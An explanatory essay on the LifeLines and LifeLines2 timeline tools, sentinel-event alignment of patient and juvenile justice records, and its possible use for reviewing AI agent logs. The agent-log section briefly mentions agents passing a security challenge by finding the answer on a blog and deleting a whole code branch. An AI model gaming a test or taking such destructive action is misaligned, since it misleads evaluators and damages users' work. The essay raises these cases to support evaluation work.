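# LifeLines, LifeLines2 and aligning event histories on a sentinel event, from patient records to AI agent runs

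## Event histories, sentinel events and agent runs

LifeLines and LifeLines2 are two programs from the University of Maryland that draw event histories as timelines. An event history, or record, is the set of time-stamped events that belong to one person or case, such as a patient's diagnoses and prescriptions or a defendant's arrests and hearings. Plaisant, Milash and colleagues (1996) presented LifeLines, which fits one person's whole record on a single screen. LifeLines2 followed in 2008. It stacks the records of many people and aligns them, sliding each one sideways until a chosen event, such as a first heart attack, falls on the same vertical line in all of them. The chosen event is called the sentinel event.

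LifeLines grew out of a project with Maryland's Department of Juvenile Justice and LifeLines2 out of work on hospital records, but neither design depends on its subject. Wang's dissertation on LifeLines2, *Interactive Visualization Techniques for Searching Temporal Categorical Data* (2010), lists web server logs and legal, academic and criminal records as other data of the same kind. A newer candidate is the log of an AI agent, a program that works through a task in many small steps and records each one. People who review these logs have many long records, something wrong in many of them, and no obvious place to start reading, a problem that would be familiar to the designers of LifeLines2.

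### Points, intervals and tables of dates

Ghosh's *An Introduction to LifeLines and the Data Structures Used in It* describes a personal history as a sequence of point events and interval events. A point event, such as a blood test or an arrest, has a single date, while an interval event, such as a hospital stay or a six-week course of tablets, has a start and an end.

Whether an event looks like a point or an interval depends partly on how somebody recorded it. Rheumatoid arthritis can last for decades, yet in a hospital database it may appear only as the date of a diagnosis. *Aligning Temporal Data by Sentinel Events*, the 2008 paper by Wang, Plaisant and colleagues that introduced LifeLines2, describes how this misleads even trained analysts. Doctors prescribe steroids for both asthma and rheumatic disease, and the database does not record the reason for a prescription. An analyst who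 sees an asthma diagnosis next to a steroid prescription, and a single rheumatism diagnosis much earlier, will tend to attribute the steroids to the asthma, because the rheumatism, which never went away, appears only as a point in the past. LifeLines draws both kinds of event, but LifeLines2 handles only point events, according to its University of Maryland project page, so its users have to keep the durations in mind.

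Even when a record does hold both ends of an interval, a table of dates makes the reader work for every comparison. Take a patient who took steroids from 28 January to 11 March 2021 and antibiotics from 4 March to 18 March. How long did the steroid course last? The reader has to count across the end of February to get 42 days. Did the two courses overlap? Now the reader needs the later of the two starts (4 March) and the earlier of the two ends (11 March), and the gap between them gives seven days. Written out, two intervals that run from *s*₁ to *e*₁ and from *s*₂ to *e*₂ overlap by

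min(*e*₁, *e*₂) − max(*s*₁, *s*₂)

whenever that number is positive. One such sum is easy. A record with ten intervals contains 45 pairs, though, and a table offers no hint about which pairs deserve the effort. On a timeline each interval is a bar, its length is the duration, and the eye does most of the arithmetic.

Plaisant and colleagues saw this problem in the juvenile justice system, where case workers browsed dozens of text screens and had trouble noticing delays among the dates. In *Viewing personal history records* (1998), Alonso, Rose and colleagues had 36 people answer questions about a personal history from either a table or a static LifeLines drawing. People answered much faster with the drawing, mainly on questions that compared intervals or connected one category of event with another. The drawing worked less well for precise dates, which a table prints, and for overlaps, presumably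 because marks in the same place obscure each other.

### Calendar time and relative time

A timeline of one record shows what happened to one person. Comparing several people raises a different difficulty, which three invented patients can illustrate. All three have asthma, and each caught pneumonia at some point.

| Patient | Event | Calendar date | Days from first pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
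| A | Asthma attack | 14 June 2018 | −283 |
| A | Asthma attack | 3 March 2019 | −21 |
| A | First pneumonia | 24 March 2019 | 0 |
| B | Asthma attack | 18 August 2021 | −19 |
| B | First pneumonia | 6 September 2021 | 0 |
| B | Second pneumonia | 2 February 2022 | +149 |
| C | Asthma attack | 20 December 2022 | −23 |
| C | First pneumonia | 12 January 2023 | 0 |
| C | Asthma attack | 5 May 2023 | +113 |

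The last column shows that every patient had an asthma attack about three weeks before their first pneumonia. This pattern is hard to see from the calendar dates, because the first pneumonias fall in three different years and seasons, and asthma attacks occur both before and after them.

Drawing the records on a shared calendar would not help much. The events span 1,786 days, so on a screen 1,000 pixels wide the three-week gap is only about 12 pixels wide, and it appears in a different place for each patient. Zooming in on patient A's pneumonia pushes B and C off the screen. Wang and colleagues describe analysts zooming and panning from one patient to the next in real records, and argue that the constant movement disrupts the visual memory they need to spot a pattern. Aligning the records on each patient's first pneumonia puts the three gaps one under another, so a single zoom enlarges them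 all.

Relative time is the time of an event minus the time of the sentinel event in the same record. The subtraction moves every event in a record by the same amount, so the order of events and the gaps between them stay the same, but the calendar dates are lost. If a wave of influenza sent many patients to hospital in one January, or the laboratory changed its test on a particular day, calendar time would show a cluster and relative time would scatter it. Calendar time is therefore better for studying outside causes that affect everyone at once, while relative time suits questions about what tends to come before or after a certain kind of event.

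An aligned picture is also easy to overinterpret. The pattern in the table was made up for the example. Even if real patients showed the same three-week gap, asthma attacks might be just as common in every other three-week stretch of their lives. The comparison also leaves out asthma patients who never caught pneumonia, because their records have no event to align on. Wang and colleagues state that proving a phenomenon takes statistical analysis. They offer their display for the earlier stage, when an analyst is still checking whether the search returned sensible records and forming ideas about what to test.

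### Two meanings of "sentinel event"

The example above is simplified from one by Wang and colleagues, in which asthma researchers want to see when attacks and treatments occur relative to a patient's first pneumonia. Wang and colleagues call this reference event the sentinel event. It need not be harmful, rare or medical. In one of their experiments, it was the day a graduate student proposed a dissertation. Analysts choose a sentinel event to study what happens around it, and they can switch to another at any time. They also choose which occurrence to use, such as a patient's first or second pneumonia.

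Hospitals use "sentinel event" in a much narrower sense. The Joint Commission, which accredits health care organisations in the United States, has had a formal policy on sentinel events since 1996. Its current *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) defines one as a patient safety event that reaches a patient and results in death, severe harm or permanent harm, provided that the event is "not primarily related to the natural course of a patient's illness or underlying condition". The event does not have to be unexpected, although people often explain the term that way. The policy also lists events that count as sentinel regardless of how much harm they cause, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. Within 45 business days, an accredited organisation must work out why the event happened and draw up a plan to prevent another.

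In LifeLines2, a sentinel event is the point from which time is measured in each record, and only this sense of the term matters for comparing records. The Joint Commission uses the term for a case that must be investigated. A heart attack that follows from a patient's heart disease can therefore be a sentinel event in LifeLines2, but it isn't one for the Joint Commission. Surgery on the wrong knee is one for the Joint Commission, and it could also serve as one in LifeLines2 if there were a few dozen such cases to compare.

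Aligning records on a sentinel event requires accurate time stamps, and Wang and colleagues list several ways in which hospital time stamps go wrong. When a new patient complains of shortness of breath and the doctor enters a diagnosis of asthma, the date shows when the doctor made the entry, but the asthma may have begun years earlier. One heart attack can also appear in the record three times in three days, because the emergency physician, the cardiologist and a billing clerk each enter it. If an analyst aligned such records on the *second* heart attack, some patients' records would be aligned on the cardiologist's note about the first.

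### Agent runs and their logs

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that pursues goals autonomously, uses tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and runs in a loop, deciding what to do next. An agent run is one attempt by an agent at a task.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide a run into inputs, an execution loop and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts, chiefly the task instructions and the list of tools. In the loop, the agent's language model writes a message, often with some reasoning in it, and the message usually triggers a tool call, such as a command to run a test. The result or error goes back to the model, which writes its next message. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer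 or hits a limit on steps, time or cost, and a grader then scores what it submitted. Runs range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps, where a step is one logged unit, usually a model message or a tool call with its result.

The log keeps these steps in order. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, sorts the contents of agent logs into the state of the agent and its surroundings, the inputs and results of each operation, measurements such as time stamps and cost, any reasoning the agent states, and information about permissions. Not every log holds all of these. In the survey, permission information means what the agent is allowed to do. A permission request is a separate event in which the agent stops to ask a person to approve an action, and a log could hold one without the other.

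An agent run is thus an event history, with the same two kinds of event. An error message is a point event. A test that takes ten minutes is an interval event, and so is the work of a sub-agent, a second agent to which the first hands part of the job. Time, however, is less straightforward than in a hospital. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The tool lays out a run along an axis of turns, one for each output of the agent. This axis shows the order of events but not the time between them, and two neighbouring turns may be a second or an hour apart.

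Agent runs also differ from patient records in that they already share a zero point. Nobody would line up attempts at one task by calendar date, because each has a first step, and counting steps from there is a form of relative time. But the runs soon diverge. One agent may reach the hard part of a task at step 12 and another at step 140, after a long detour, so step 50 in the first run isn't comparable to step 50 in the second. Aligning runs on a later event is worth the effort only if it is more useful than aligning them on the first step, which every run already has.

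Reviewers, who read runs afterwards to find out what happened, can have a great many to read. An agent given the same task twice may take different routes, so evaluators repeat each task. Dubois and colleagues describe a test in which agents attempted 40 computer security challenges ten times each, for a total of 400 runs. For a larger analysis they assembled 1,247 logs from four models on 15 challenges, or roughly 80 per challenge. Collecting hundreds of runs of a single task would take more models or more repeats, which is plausible for short, cheap tasks. But long tasks are expensive, so evaluators can repeat them only a few times, as Pilditch and colleagues point out. The single run they examine, an attempt at a piece of machine learning research, included 554 tool calls by the main agent and 79 handovers to sub-agents. It produced about 13 million tokens, the fragments of words that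 language models read and write.

Reviewers still have to read agent logs because a score doesn't show how a run passed or failed. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a project's code. Both get the same pass-or-fail score. A passing score can also mislead, as when an agent finds the answer to a security challenge on somebody's blog. Since nobody can read every log in a large collection, Dubois and colleagues advise reviewers to read a sample. They suggest that the turns around a moment of interest, say five before and five after, can be more useful than a whole transcript.

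That advice is already close to alignment. A reviewer who reads the five turns on either side of an error in one run, then does the same in forty others, is comparing histories around a sentinel event from memory. LifeLines2 would put these windows on one screen. The evidence on when this helps a person find what went wrong comes from a controlled experiment with LifeLines2, which used made-up records of graduate students, and from studies with real patient records in hospitals. Reviewers of agent runs must identify the sentinel event before they can align anything. A doctor has at least written "pneumonia" beside a date, but two reviewers may disagree about which step was an agent's first error, meaning the earliest step that somebody judges to be a mistake.

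## LifeLines: one person's record on one screen

In the mid-1990s, about 600 employees of the Maryland Department of Juvenile Justice used one information system to process more than 50,000 delinquency cases a year. A case usually began with a complaint after the police had intervened. Case workers then had to make decisions based on the young person's current situation and earlier cases, but Plaisant and colleagues found it very difficult to get an overview of either from the system.

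Staff typed codes to reach screens that contained more codes. In the example that Plaisant and colleagues print, the county appears only as "24". Lists of cases, placements and reviews filled screen after screen, and the details were in complex forms underneath, so important notes were hard to find. At a standard training session, the researchers learned that the "trick is that you have to find the magic case". With luck, a user would follow the right path to a case in which somebody had entered a lot of information.

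Many clerks, field workers and detention centre staff added entries to each record over months or years, from different places and with little contact between them. Colleagues could easily miss a new entry, and mistakes were common and often went unnoticed in the text.

The University of Maryland worked with the department from August 1994 to December 1996. Its web page about the project, *User Interfaces for Juvenile Justice Information Systems*, describes how the researchers first observed and interviewed staff, then surveyed 300 users about their satisfaction with the system. The researchers later proposed several new interfaces, including LifeLines. Its designers wanted the whole record to fit on one screen, with critical information visible in that first view and every detail one or two clicks away.

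### The sample youth record

The 1996 paper explains the design using an invented youth named Bart Simpson, who has been involved with the department for about a year. Time runs from left to right, and a thin vertical line marks each new year. The screen is divided into horizontal regions with alternating background colours, each showing one facet, or kind of information, from the person's record.

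| Facet | How LifeLines draws it | Contents of the sample record |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | One line per case | Two cases of breaking and entering, one car theft, one attempted murder |
| Placements | One line per stay | A drug abuse programme, the Cheltenham residential treatment centre, the Waxter detention centre |
| Assignments | Lines with the workers' names | The workers responsible for Bart over time, most recently Brown |
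| Reviews | One icon per review | Dated assessments of Bart's needs or progress |

The right-hand end of the drawing shows Bart's current status. Only the attempted murder case is still open, awaiting a decision. The region below shows that he is currently in detention at Waxter because of that case. A case worker who has never met Bart can learn this without reading a form.

Earlier in the record, the department handled both breaking and entering cases informally, and closed the first after three months. The car theft went to court, which found Bart delinquent, the juvenile equivalent of guilty. He was then placed at Cheltenham, and the case closed several months later. The reader can see all of this from the lengths, positions and labels of a few lines.

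The drawing also serves as a menu. Clicking a worker's name brings up contact details, and clicking a review icon opens the report in a window over the timeline. Clicking lines and labels brings up details of the cases and placements. Plaisant and colleagues count about 35 detail screens reachable in one step from Bart's record, and about 100 from a more complex one.

Clicking also shows which events are related, since events close together on the timeline may have little to do with each other. For example, the lines alone don't show whether Bart attended the drug abuse programme because of a breaking and entering case or because of the car theft. When the user clicks on the programme, LifeLines highlights the case it belongs to, which is one of the two for breaking and entering, and the social worker assigned to that case.

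Some information doesn't fit on a timeline, so Bart's name, age and picture appear at the top of the screen, beside buttons that lead to his contact details, aliases, education, work and medical status. Critical keywords from those screens, such as a suicide risk, stay visible in the overview. The designers also suggested colouring the buttons to show how current their information was, so that a case worker could see, for example, that the school details were out of date before relying on them.

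### Severity, progress and the silhouette

In LifeLines, a thicker case line means a more serious offence. Underage drinking would be a very thin line, car theft is a medium one and attempted murder is a thick one. The shade of the line shows how far the case has gone through the system. Bart's car theft line gets darker when the case goes to court and darker again when the court finds him delinquent. The attempted murder line is pale because that case has hardly begun.

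These codes become more important as records grow. Many youths in Maryland had too many cases to fit on a page of labelled lines, and Plaisant and colleagues expected that medical records or biographies might need 50 or 100 lines. They considered scroll bars, the usual remedy, inadequate and possibly harmful for an overview, because people forget to scroll or don't realise that part of the picture is out of sight. A case worker who unknowingly missed the bottom third of a record would be worse off than one who knew the record was incomplete.

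LifeLines therefore keeps everything on the screen and gives up detail. It moves the lines closer together and removes the labels, creating a view the designers call a "silhouette". The user can still see the number of cases, how serious they are, the types of placement and the dates of reviews. Pointing at a line brings back its label, and selecting it brings back the labels of everything connected with the same case. For exceptionally large records, the designers proposed a "shadow", which would also remove the blank space and the differences in line thickness so that hundreds of lines could fit on the screen.

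After seeing the overview, users can expand one facet, concentrate on one case or enlarge a period of time. Enlarging stretches only the horizontal axis, and there are surprisingly many ways to control it. The juvenile justice prototype used a scroll bar with two adjustable ends, which worked adequately but was unfamiliar to users. A later mock-up had buttons that stretched or compressed time around the item the user last selected.

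The silhouette has a drawback that the designers don't spell out. It removes the words but keeps the thickness of the lines, so a case worker's first view of the longest records consists almost entirely of the designers' codes. The fairness of those codes therefore matters most for the youths with the longest records.

### The design review

Plaisant and colleagues showed a working prototype to about 60 staff during an all-day review. The group included social workers, supervisors and a few administrators from field offices, detention facilities and other parts of the department. They came in groups of four or five, watched a 20-minute demonstration and then explored a few records the researchers had prepared from real ones.

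Most of them were very enthusiastic. They liked having an overview and being able to open a review with one click, where the old system required a series of codes and screens. Their enthusiasm is weak evidence for the design, because the designers gave the demonstration and chose the records, and the existing system was bad enough that almost any replacement might have looked attractive. This kind of evaluation is better at exposing problems than at showing that a design works.

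It did expose problems, including data entry errors in the department's own records that would have been hard to find in the text screens. Plaisant and colleagues explain that a timeline makes it easier to notice a case left open by mistake, an overdue review or a court that is taking too long to decide. A case that should have closed in March but has no closing date appears as a line that runs to today. In a table, the same mistake is an empty cell, which is easy to miss because such tables tend to have many cells that are empty for good reasons.

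A line that runs to the present might mean a clerical error or a case that really has stayed open for a year. The drawing can't show which explanation is correct, but it gives the case worker a reason to check.

A few of the staff worried that the thickness and colour coding would cause bias, because it showed severity so prominently when the underlying entry might be wrong or uncertain. Plaisant and colleagues found it odd that error-prone data seemed to bother people less when a clumsy system kept it out of view. They still agreed that the coding was very powerful and needed care to keep the overviews from misleading people.

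The worry seems well founded. In Bart's record, the line for the attempted murder is thick because the charge is grave, although no court has decided whether he did it. The pale shade shows that the charge is undecided, but readers have to learn what the shade means, whereas they notice a thick line without any training. A case worker with several minutes to spend on the record would probably read it correctly, but one who glances at it before a meeting may take in little more than "attempted murder".

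The published version of the paper adds that severity levels follow a policy, so individual workers don't decide how thick to make a line. That protects Bart from a worker who dislikes him, but it leaves open whether the seriousness of an accusation should be the most visible thing about a record. The designers could have reversed the two codes, using thickness for what a court had established and shade for the seriousness of the charge. A youth with an unproven serious charge would then look less alarming, but a case worker might overlook a charge that called for urgent action.

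The staff also asked for several additions:

- future events, such as a court hearing or the planned end of a placement;
- exact dates, perhaps through a cursor that moves from event to event;
- a way to mark informal groups of cases, since a youth who steals the radios from ten cars can end up with ten separate cases;
- a connection with data entry, which the prototype left out.

The request about car radios is about bias as much as convenience. Ten lines look like ten offences on ten occasions, and a reader would judge the youth differently if they knew that all ten came from one night in one car park.

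### From court cases to a sprained knee

The prototype read its data in a simple format, so the designers could try it on other histories, including their own résumés. Medical records were a more serious use. According to the University of Maryland laboratory's project page, *LifeLines for Visualizing Patient Records*, the laboratory began working with IBM's Watson Research Center and the health care provider Kaiser Permanente Colorado in 1995. At the time, the system IBM had built for Kaiser was one of the very few that combined notes, pharmacy data and test results from different sources.

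The 1996 paper includes a mock-up of a medical record as it might look at the end of August. The patient has diabetes, which appears both among the medical alerts at the top of the screen and as a line in the region for health problems. He takes insulin and sees a specialist regularly.

Early in May he sprains his knee. His usual doctor, Dr. Wood, refers him to an orthopaedist, Dr. Jones. The patient wants a second opinion and goes to Dr. Hansen, who prescribes a painkiller and suggests surgery. Dr. Hansen then operates on the ligament during a short hospital stay. From then on the line for the knee gets thinner as the injury heals, and the dose of painkiller falls. Physical therapy sessions appear at longer and longer intervals. The last two haven't happened yet, so they are grey and lie to the right of a dashed line marking today's date.

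Meanwhile the patient develops an ear infection. Dr. Wood sees in the alerts that the patient is allergic to penicillin and prescribes a different antibiotic. The allergy is the most important fact in the record for this prescription, but a pure timeline might have omitted it because it isn't an event.

The knee injury involves four doctors, one hospital, a drug and a course of therapy. A conventional record would list these separately under consultations, admissions and medications. The mock-up also keeps them in separate regions, but it colours everything related to the knee green and everything related to the ear magenta. A doctor can follow the green marks from the first visit to the last therapy session.

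Colour can show only one such scheme at a time. A doctor who wants to find everything connected with Dr. Wood needs a different version, which gives each physician a colour but no longer links the events of the knee injury in green. In the youth record, colour showed a case's progress through the system. After the staff in Maryland proposed various alternative layouts, Plaisant and colleagues concluded that users or their technical support would need control panels to change how the data appeared. These make the software more adaptable, but two people looking at the same record can then see different things stand out.

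A good colour scheme can show that events belong together, but not that the second opinion led to the operation, or that the operation was the reason for the therapy. A doctor using LifeLines has to infer those links from the order of events and from medical knowledge. Park and Choi (2014) later proposed the V-Model, a display that draws causal relations explicitly on a patient's timeline, using data from the narrative text of clinical documents. For that display, a person or a program has to decide what caused what before the timeline is drawn.

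Plaisant and colleagues cite an earlier finding from heart, lung and kidney clinics as evidence that summaries help patients. In the second year after those clinics introduced summaries of their records, hospital stays were a week shorter on average. Those summaries were not LifeLines drawings, so the finding supports giving doctors an overview but does not show whether a timeline is a better overview than a well-written page.

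By 1998 the mock-up had become a working clinical prototype written in Java. Plaisant and colleagues, now with co-authors from IBM and Kaiser Permanente, described how it drew problems, diagnoses, test results and medications as dots or horizontal lines. The whole record stayed on one screen, and users could zoom in for more detail. One demonstration used real patient data, and another used imaginary patients with a richer set of visual codes.

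The designers also wanted LifeLines to serve as an index to documents kept in different offices. An overview could do this because it needs only high-level data, such as the existence, type and date of an event. A new doctor could see that an operation took place in a certain hospital and request the report from there. Patients would carry the overview and decide who could copy which part, giving a doctor the medical facet but not the bank accounts. Plaisant and colleagues recognised that such records would never be perfectly accurate, so they recommended making uncertain information look uncertain. An approximate date of birth, for example, would appear differently from a verified one.

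### The experiment against a table

The design review could not show whether people read a timeline better than a table. Alonso and colleagues later tested this. Their LifeLines drawing was static, so participants could not click, highlight or zoom. The experiment therefore tested the picture alone, without the features the designers relied on to make up for its weaknesses.

Readers were also faster with the drawing when a question connected different categories of event. Suppose a reader wants to know who Bart's case worker was when he entered Cheltenham. With a table, the reader looks up the date of entry among the placements, remembers it, and searches the assignments for a period that includes it. With LifeLines, the reader finds the start of the Cheltenham line and looks straight down to find the case worker.

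In a follow-up satisfaction questionnaire, answers to nine of the eleven questions favoured LifeLines. Alonso and colleagues also gave a memory test at the end, and people who had used LifeLines recalled significantly more (*p* < .004). If the two formats were equally memorable, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in fewer than four in a thousand experiments. The *p*-value doesn't measure how much more people remembered. The result is still interesting because the LifeLines users also answered faster, so they may well have spent less time looking at the record, yet they remembered more of it.

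The experiment also included a "first impression" test, which bears on the worry the Maryland staff had raised. It showed that LifeLines can reduce some of the biases of a tabular summary. One possible source of bias is that a table gives every case a row of the same height, whether it lasted two weeks or two years. A youth with ten cases of stealing car radios takes up ten times as much of the page as one with a single charge of attempted murder, so a reader who skims the table could end up judging people by the number of rows.

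This result favors LifeLines, but it doesn't answer the staff's objection. They were worried about thick lines, which tables don't have, and a drawing can correct some of a table's distortions while introducing others. A direct test would be to show people the same record with and without the severity coding and ask what they thought of the youth. It would also help to recruit case workers and have them make decisions like those they make at work, such as choosing a placement, because answering set questions quickly and accurately is useful for such decisions but doesn't guarantee good ones.

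The static display worked poorly for precise dates and overlaps, and also for what Alonso and colleagues call attribute coding, which presumably means using features such as colour and thickness to carry information. If participants had trouble with the coding, that is one more reason to doubt that a hurried case worker would read a thick, pale line correctly.

Dates are hard to read precisely and icons overlap because a screen has limited width. LifeLines prototypes of the late 1990s were designed for displays 1,024 pixels wide. If a one-year record fills that width, each day gets about 2.8 pixels, and a careful reader might place an event to within a day or two. In a ten-year record, each pixel covers about three and a half days. A 16-pixel icon then covers 57 days, so the icons for two reviews less than eight weeks apart will partly overlap. Fitting everything on one screen is the main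 strength of LifeLines, but it makes imprecise dates and overlapping icons unavoidable in a static picture of a long record.

Alonso and colleagues proposed simple interactive remedies, and the final prototype for the department included several features of this kind. When the user places the cursor on an event, a box shows its full label and dates. Zooming separates marks that are too close together. The lower part of the screen lists events in words, and the user can restrict the list to one type, such as placements. Keeping something like a table below the drawing seems sensible, because each format had done better at different things.

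By then the department was redesigning its whole information system around graphical interfaces, with help from the Maryland laboratory and the company Cognetics. *Life cycle of user interface techniques* (Rose, Ellis and colleagues, 1998) presents this as a case study of how a research laboratory's exploratory prototypes change to meet the requirements of a finished product.

The ideas behind the patient version outlasted the program. Its code was last compiled in 1998, and web browsers stopped running it for security reasons, although the source remains available. The University of Maryland page lists eight later systems that use some of the same principles, including Harvard's i2b2, the patient website PatientsLikeMe and several commercial record systems. The list, which comes from the designers, is evidence that timelines of this sort found a use in health care, but it doesn't show whether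 doctors who use them treat patients better.

### Where a single record stops being enough

Suppose a supervisor in Maryland opens Bart's record and sees that the court took a long time to deal with the car theft. To find out whether the court is always this slow, the supervisor would have to open other youths' records in LifeLines one at a time and remember each delay.

Comparing the drawings from memory is hard because LifeLines fits the time scale to each person. A line a tenth of the drawing's width represents about five weeks in a one-year record and a year in a ten-year record. Vertical lines at each new year show the difference in scale, but the supervisor still has to convert each length before comparing it with the last. Even if the scales were identical, the delays would appear in different parts of the drawing because each youth went to court on a different date.

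The juvenile justice project separately proposed an interactive display of case statistics for questions about many cases at once. Managers could filter it to look for trends and anomalies. The supervisor could use the statistics to find out how long the court took on average, but not what usually happened to a youth in the weeks before and after the hearing, such as a change of case worker or a move to another placement. To see that, the supervisor needs many histories on the same screen and at the same scale, whereas LifeLines uses the whole screen for one history.

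## LifeLines2: aligning, ranking and filtering many records

LifeLines2 shows each record as a narrow horizontal strip with the record's ID on the left. It stacks the strips over one time axis, so dozens of histories appear at the same scale. Each event is a small coloured triangle, and each type of event has its own line within the strip. The user scrolls down to see strips that don't fit on the screen.

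LifeLines2 is used to examine the records that a database search returns. Wang and colleagues worked with data from i2b2, the Harvard system for querying patient records. An analyst could search i2b2 for every patient diagnosed with both asthma and pneumonia, but Wang explains that its standard interface could not search for pneumonia *after* asthma. The analyst had to work out the order from the patients' records.

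Wang and colleagues demonstrate alignment on real patient records. A calendar axis clearly shows that asthma and pneumonia often occurred close together, but not whether the asthma came before or after a patient's first pneumonia. The order is easy to see once the user aligns the records on the first pneumonia and zooms in. Three of the five patients in view had an asthma diagnosis at the same time as the pneumonia or within the month before it.

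### Aligning four records by hand

LifeLines2 reads a plain text file in which each line is one event, with tab-separated columns for the record's ID, the type of event and the time stamp. The lines can be in any order, and a time stamp can be a date alone or include the time down to the millisecond. Nothing in the format is specific to medicine, and Wang's sample file lists athletes and their injuries.

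To align the records, the user picks a type of event and an occurrence *n*, such as the first pneumonia. The program then does the following:

1. In each record *r*, it finds the *n*th event of the chosen type. Call the time of this event *s*ᵣ.
2. It gives every event in the record a relative time, *τ* = *t* − *s*ᵣ, where *t* is the original time stamp.
3. It drops any record with fewer than *n* events of the chosen type, since there is nothing to subtract.
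4. It redraws the remaining records on an axis with labels such as "−1 month" and "+1 month".

The table applies this to four invented records. The first three columns show what the input file would contain, and the last two give times relative to two different choices of sentinel event.

| Record | Event | Time stamp | Days from first pneumonia | Days from last pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Asthma | 2019-02-20 | −273 | −273 |
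| 101 | Asthma | 2019-11-03 | −17 | −17 |
| 101 | Pneumonia | 2019-11-20 | 0 | 0 |
| 102 | Pneumonia | 2016-03-08 | 0 | −685 |
| 102 | Asthma | 2016-04-12 | +35 | −650 |
| 102 | Asthma | 2016-12-01 | +268 | −417 |
| 102 | Asthma | 2017-10-30 | +601 | −84 |
| 102 | Pneumonia | 2018-01-22 | +685 | 0 |
| 103 | Asthma | 2021-06-14 | 0 | 0 |
| 103 | Pneumonia | 2021-06-14 | 0 | 0 |
| 104 | Asthma | 2014-09-01 | – | – |
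| 104 | Asthma | 2015-04-19 | – | – |

When the records are aligned with each patient's first pneumonia at time zero, patient 101's asthma attacks all come before it and patient 102's all come after. Patient 103 has both diagnoses on the same day, probably because both were made at one visit, and the order of the two illnesses can't be determined from the record. Patient 104 never had pneumonia and so disappears from the display, which can bias an analyst's conclusions about people with asthma.

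LifeLines2 marks zero with a thick white band that doesn't represent any length of time. The band pushes events that almost coincide with the sentinel event to the side so that they don't cover it. As a result, distances right beside the band are not quite to scale.

### The first, the last or all of them

The choice of occurrence can reverse the answer. If the user aligns on the *last* pneumonia, nothing changes for patients 101 and 103, who each had only one, but all of patient 102's asthma attacks now fall before zero. Both alignments are correct but answer different questions, so an analyst who forgets which occurrence is at zero could easily report the wrong result. Aligning on the second pneumonia would leave only patient 102 on the screen.

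Users can count occurrences from either end of the record, so they can also choose the second from last. An interval, such as a hospital stay, could be aligned on its start, end or midpoint. LifeLines2 doesn't need this choice because it handles only point events, but its successor, EventFlow, also works with intervals, according to the University of Maryland page.

Wang's medical collaborators found that aligning on the *n*th occurrence was sometimes not what they needed. Doctors define many conditions by whether certain events happen within a certain time of each other, regardless of whether one of them is, say, a patient's first heart attack or fourth. Wang therefore added an option to align on all occurrences. A record can't have two zeros on the same axis, so the program draws a copy of the record for each occurrence. Patient 102 gets two strips, one with the 2016 pneumonia at zero and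 one with the 2018 pneumonia there.

This makes some searches much simpler. When a user selects a stretch of time in this view, the program finds every patient with an event in that stretch around *any* occurrence (Wang, Plaisant and colleagues, *Temporal Summaries*, 2009). If the user selects asthma attacks in the 90 days before zero, patient 101 qualifies because of the attack 17 days before zero. Patient 102 also qualifies, because one attack came 84 days before the second pneumonia. If only the first pneumonia had been placed at zero, the selection would have missed patient 102.

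The duplicates also make the display easier to misread. The records of patients 101, 102 and 103 contain six asthma attacks in total, but the screen now shows nine because patient 102's three attacks appear twice, after zero in one strip and before zero in the other. Someone counting triangles to see whether asthma usually comes before pneumonia would count patient 102's attacks on both sides. Patients with more pneumonias also take up more strips, so the sickest people can take up much of the display. Counting patients instead of triangles avoids some of this, but the user has to remember that neighbouring strips may belong to the same person.

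There can also be too many strips. One hospital data set had 8,487 records and almost 70,000 entries for a single group of drugs. When Wang aligned it on all of those entries, LifeLines2 tried to create a strip for each one and needed too much memory. He rewrote the program to build only the strips visible on the screen. That solved the memory problem, but 70,000 strips are still too many to scroll through.

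### Why one zoom is enough

The first pneumonias of patients 101, 102 and 103 are spread over more than five years, so no close-up on a calendar axis can show them all. When each first pneumonia is placed at day zero, a single zoom to between −60 and +60 days shows patient 101's attack at −17, patient 102's at +35 and patient 103's at zero. The same zoom would work just as well for 300 patients. The user also no longer has to remember the scale of one view while looking at the next, as the supervisor had to when comparing court delays in LifeLines.

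Users still have to scroll through the stack of records. Wang analysed logs of 426 sessions with LifeLines2, from his work with the Washington Hospital Center. People scrolled in every session, about 16 times on average, and used the zoom-in command only about 1.5 times, although they also adjusted the time range with a slider. The logs show that people kept going back to the individual records, which surprised Wang. He thought that seeing the details reassured analysts that no data had gone missing along the way. It would take a controlled experiment to find out what people would have done without alignment.

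### Ranking and filtering

Alignment shifts records horizontally but doesn't change their vertical order, which is alphabetical by ID unless the user ranks them. LifeLines2 ranks records by the number of events of a chosen type. When the aligned records are ranked by asthma attacks, record 102 comes first with three, followed by 101 with two and 103 with one.

Wang and colleagues describe ranking patients by their number of asthma events as a way to bring the more severe cases to the top. But this count is a rough measure of severity, because it also rises when a patient has a longer record, sees doctors more often or has the same attack entered twice. It also covers the whole record, regardless of when the asthma occurred relative to the sentinel event. Patient 102 ranks first despite having had no asthma before the first pneumonia. One of the medical professionals who tried LifeLines2 suggested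 ranking by how events relate in time to the sentinel event, which would have suited the asthma question better.

A user can filter records by a minimum number of events, such as two pneumonias, or by a sequence, such as asthma followed by pneumonia. Later versions highlight the matching records and let the user decide whether to keep or remove them.

The sequence "asthma, then pneumonia" selects patients 101 and 102 from the four invented records, but not 103 or 104. Patient 102 matches because three asthma attacks came before the *second* pneumonia. Patient 103 doesn't match because the two diagnoses are on the same date, and LifeLines2 requires each event in a sequence to have a later time stamp than the one before.

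An analyst who had aligned the records on the first pneumonia might well misinterpret this result, because the filter ignores the alignment. "Pneumonia" in the sequence matches any pneumonia, even though the screen shows the first one at time zero. Wang recognised the problem and proposed a future option to include the aligned event itself in a sequence.

There were already two ways around this. After the first experiments, Wang extended the event-count filter so that it could count only events before or only events after the alignment point. Requiring at least one asthma attack before that point leaves patient 101. The other way is to include an *absent* event in the sequence, as in "no pneumonia, then asthma, then pneumonia". Patient 102 fails this test because every asthma attack in the record comes after a pneumonia.

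Searching for absent events is useful in other cases too. Wang mentions researchers looking for patients with no history of heart problems who developed high blood pressure, received no treatment and then had a heart attack.
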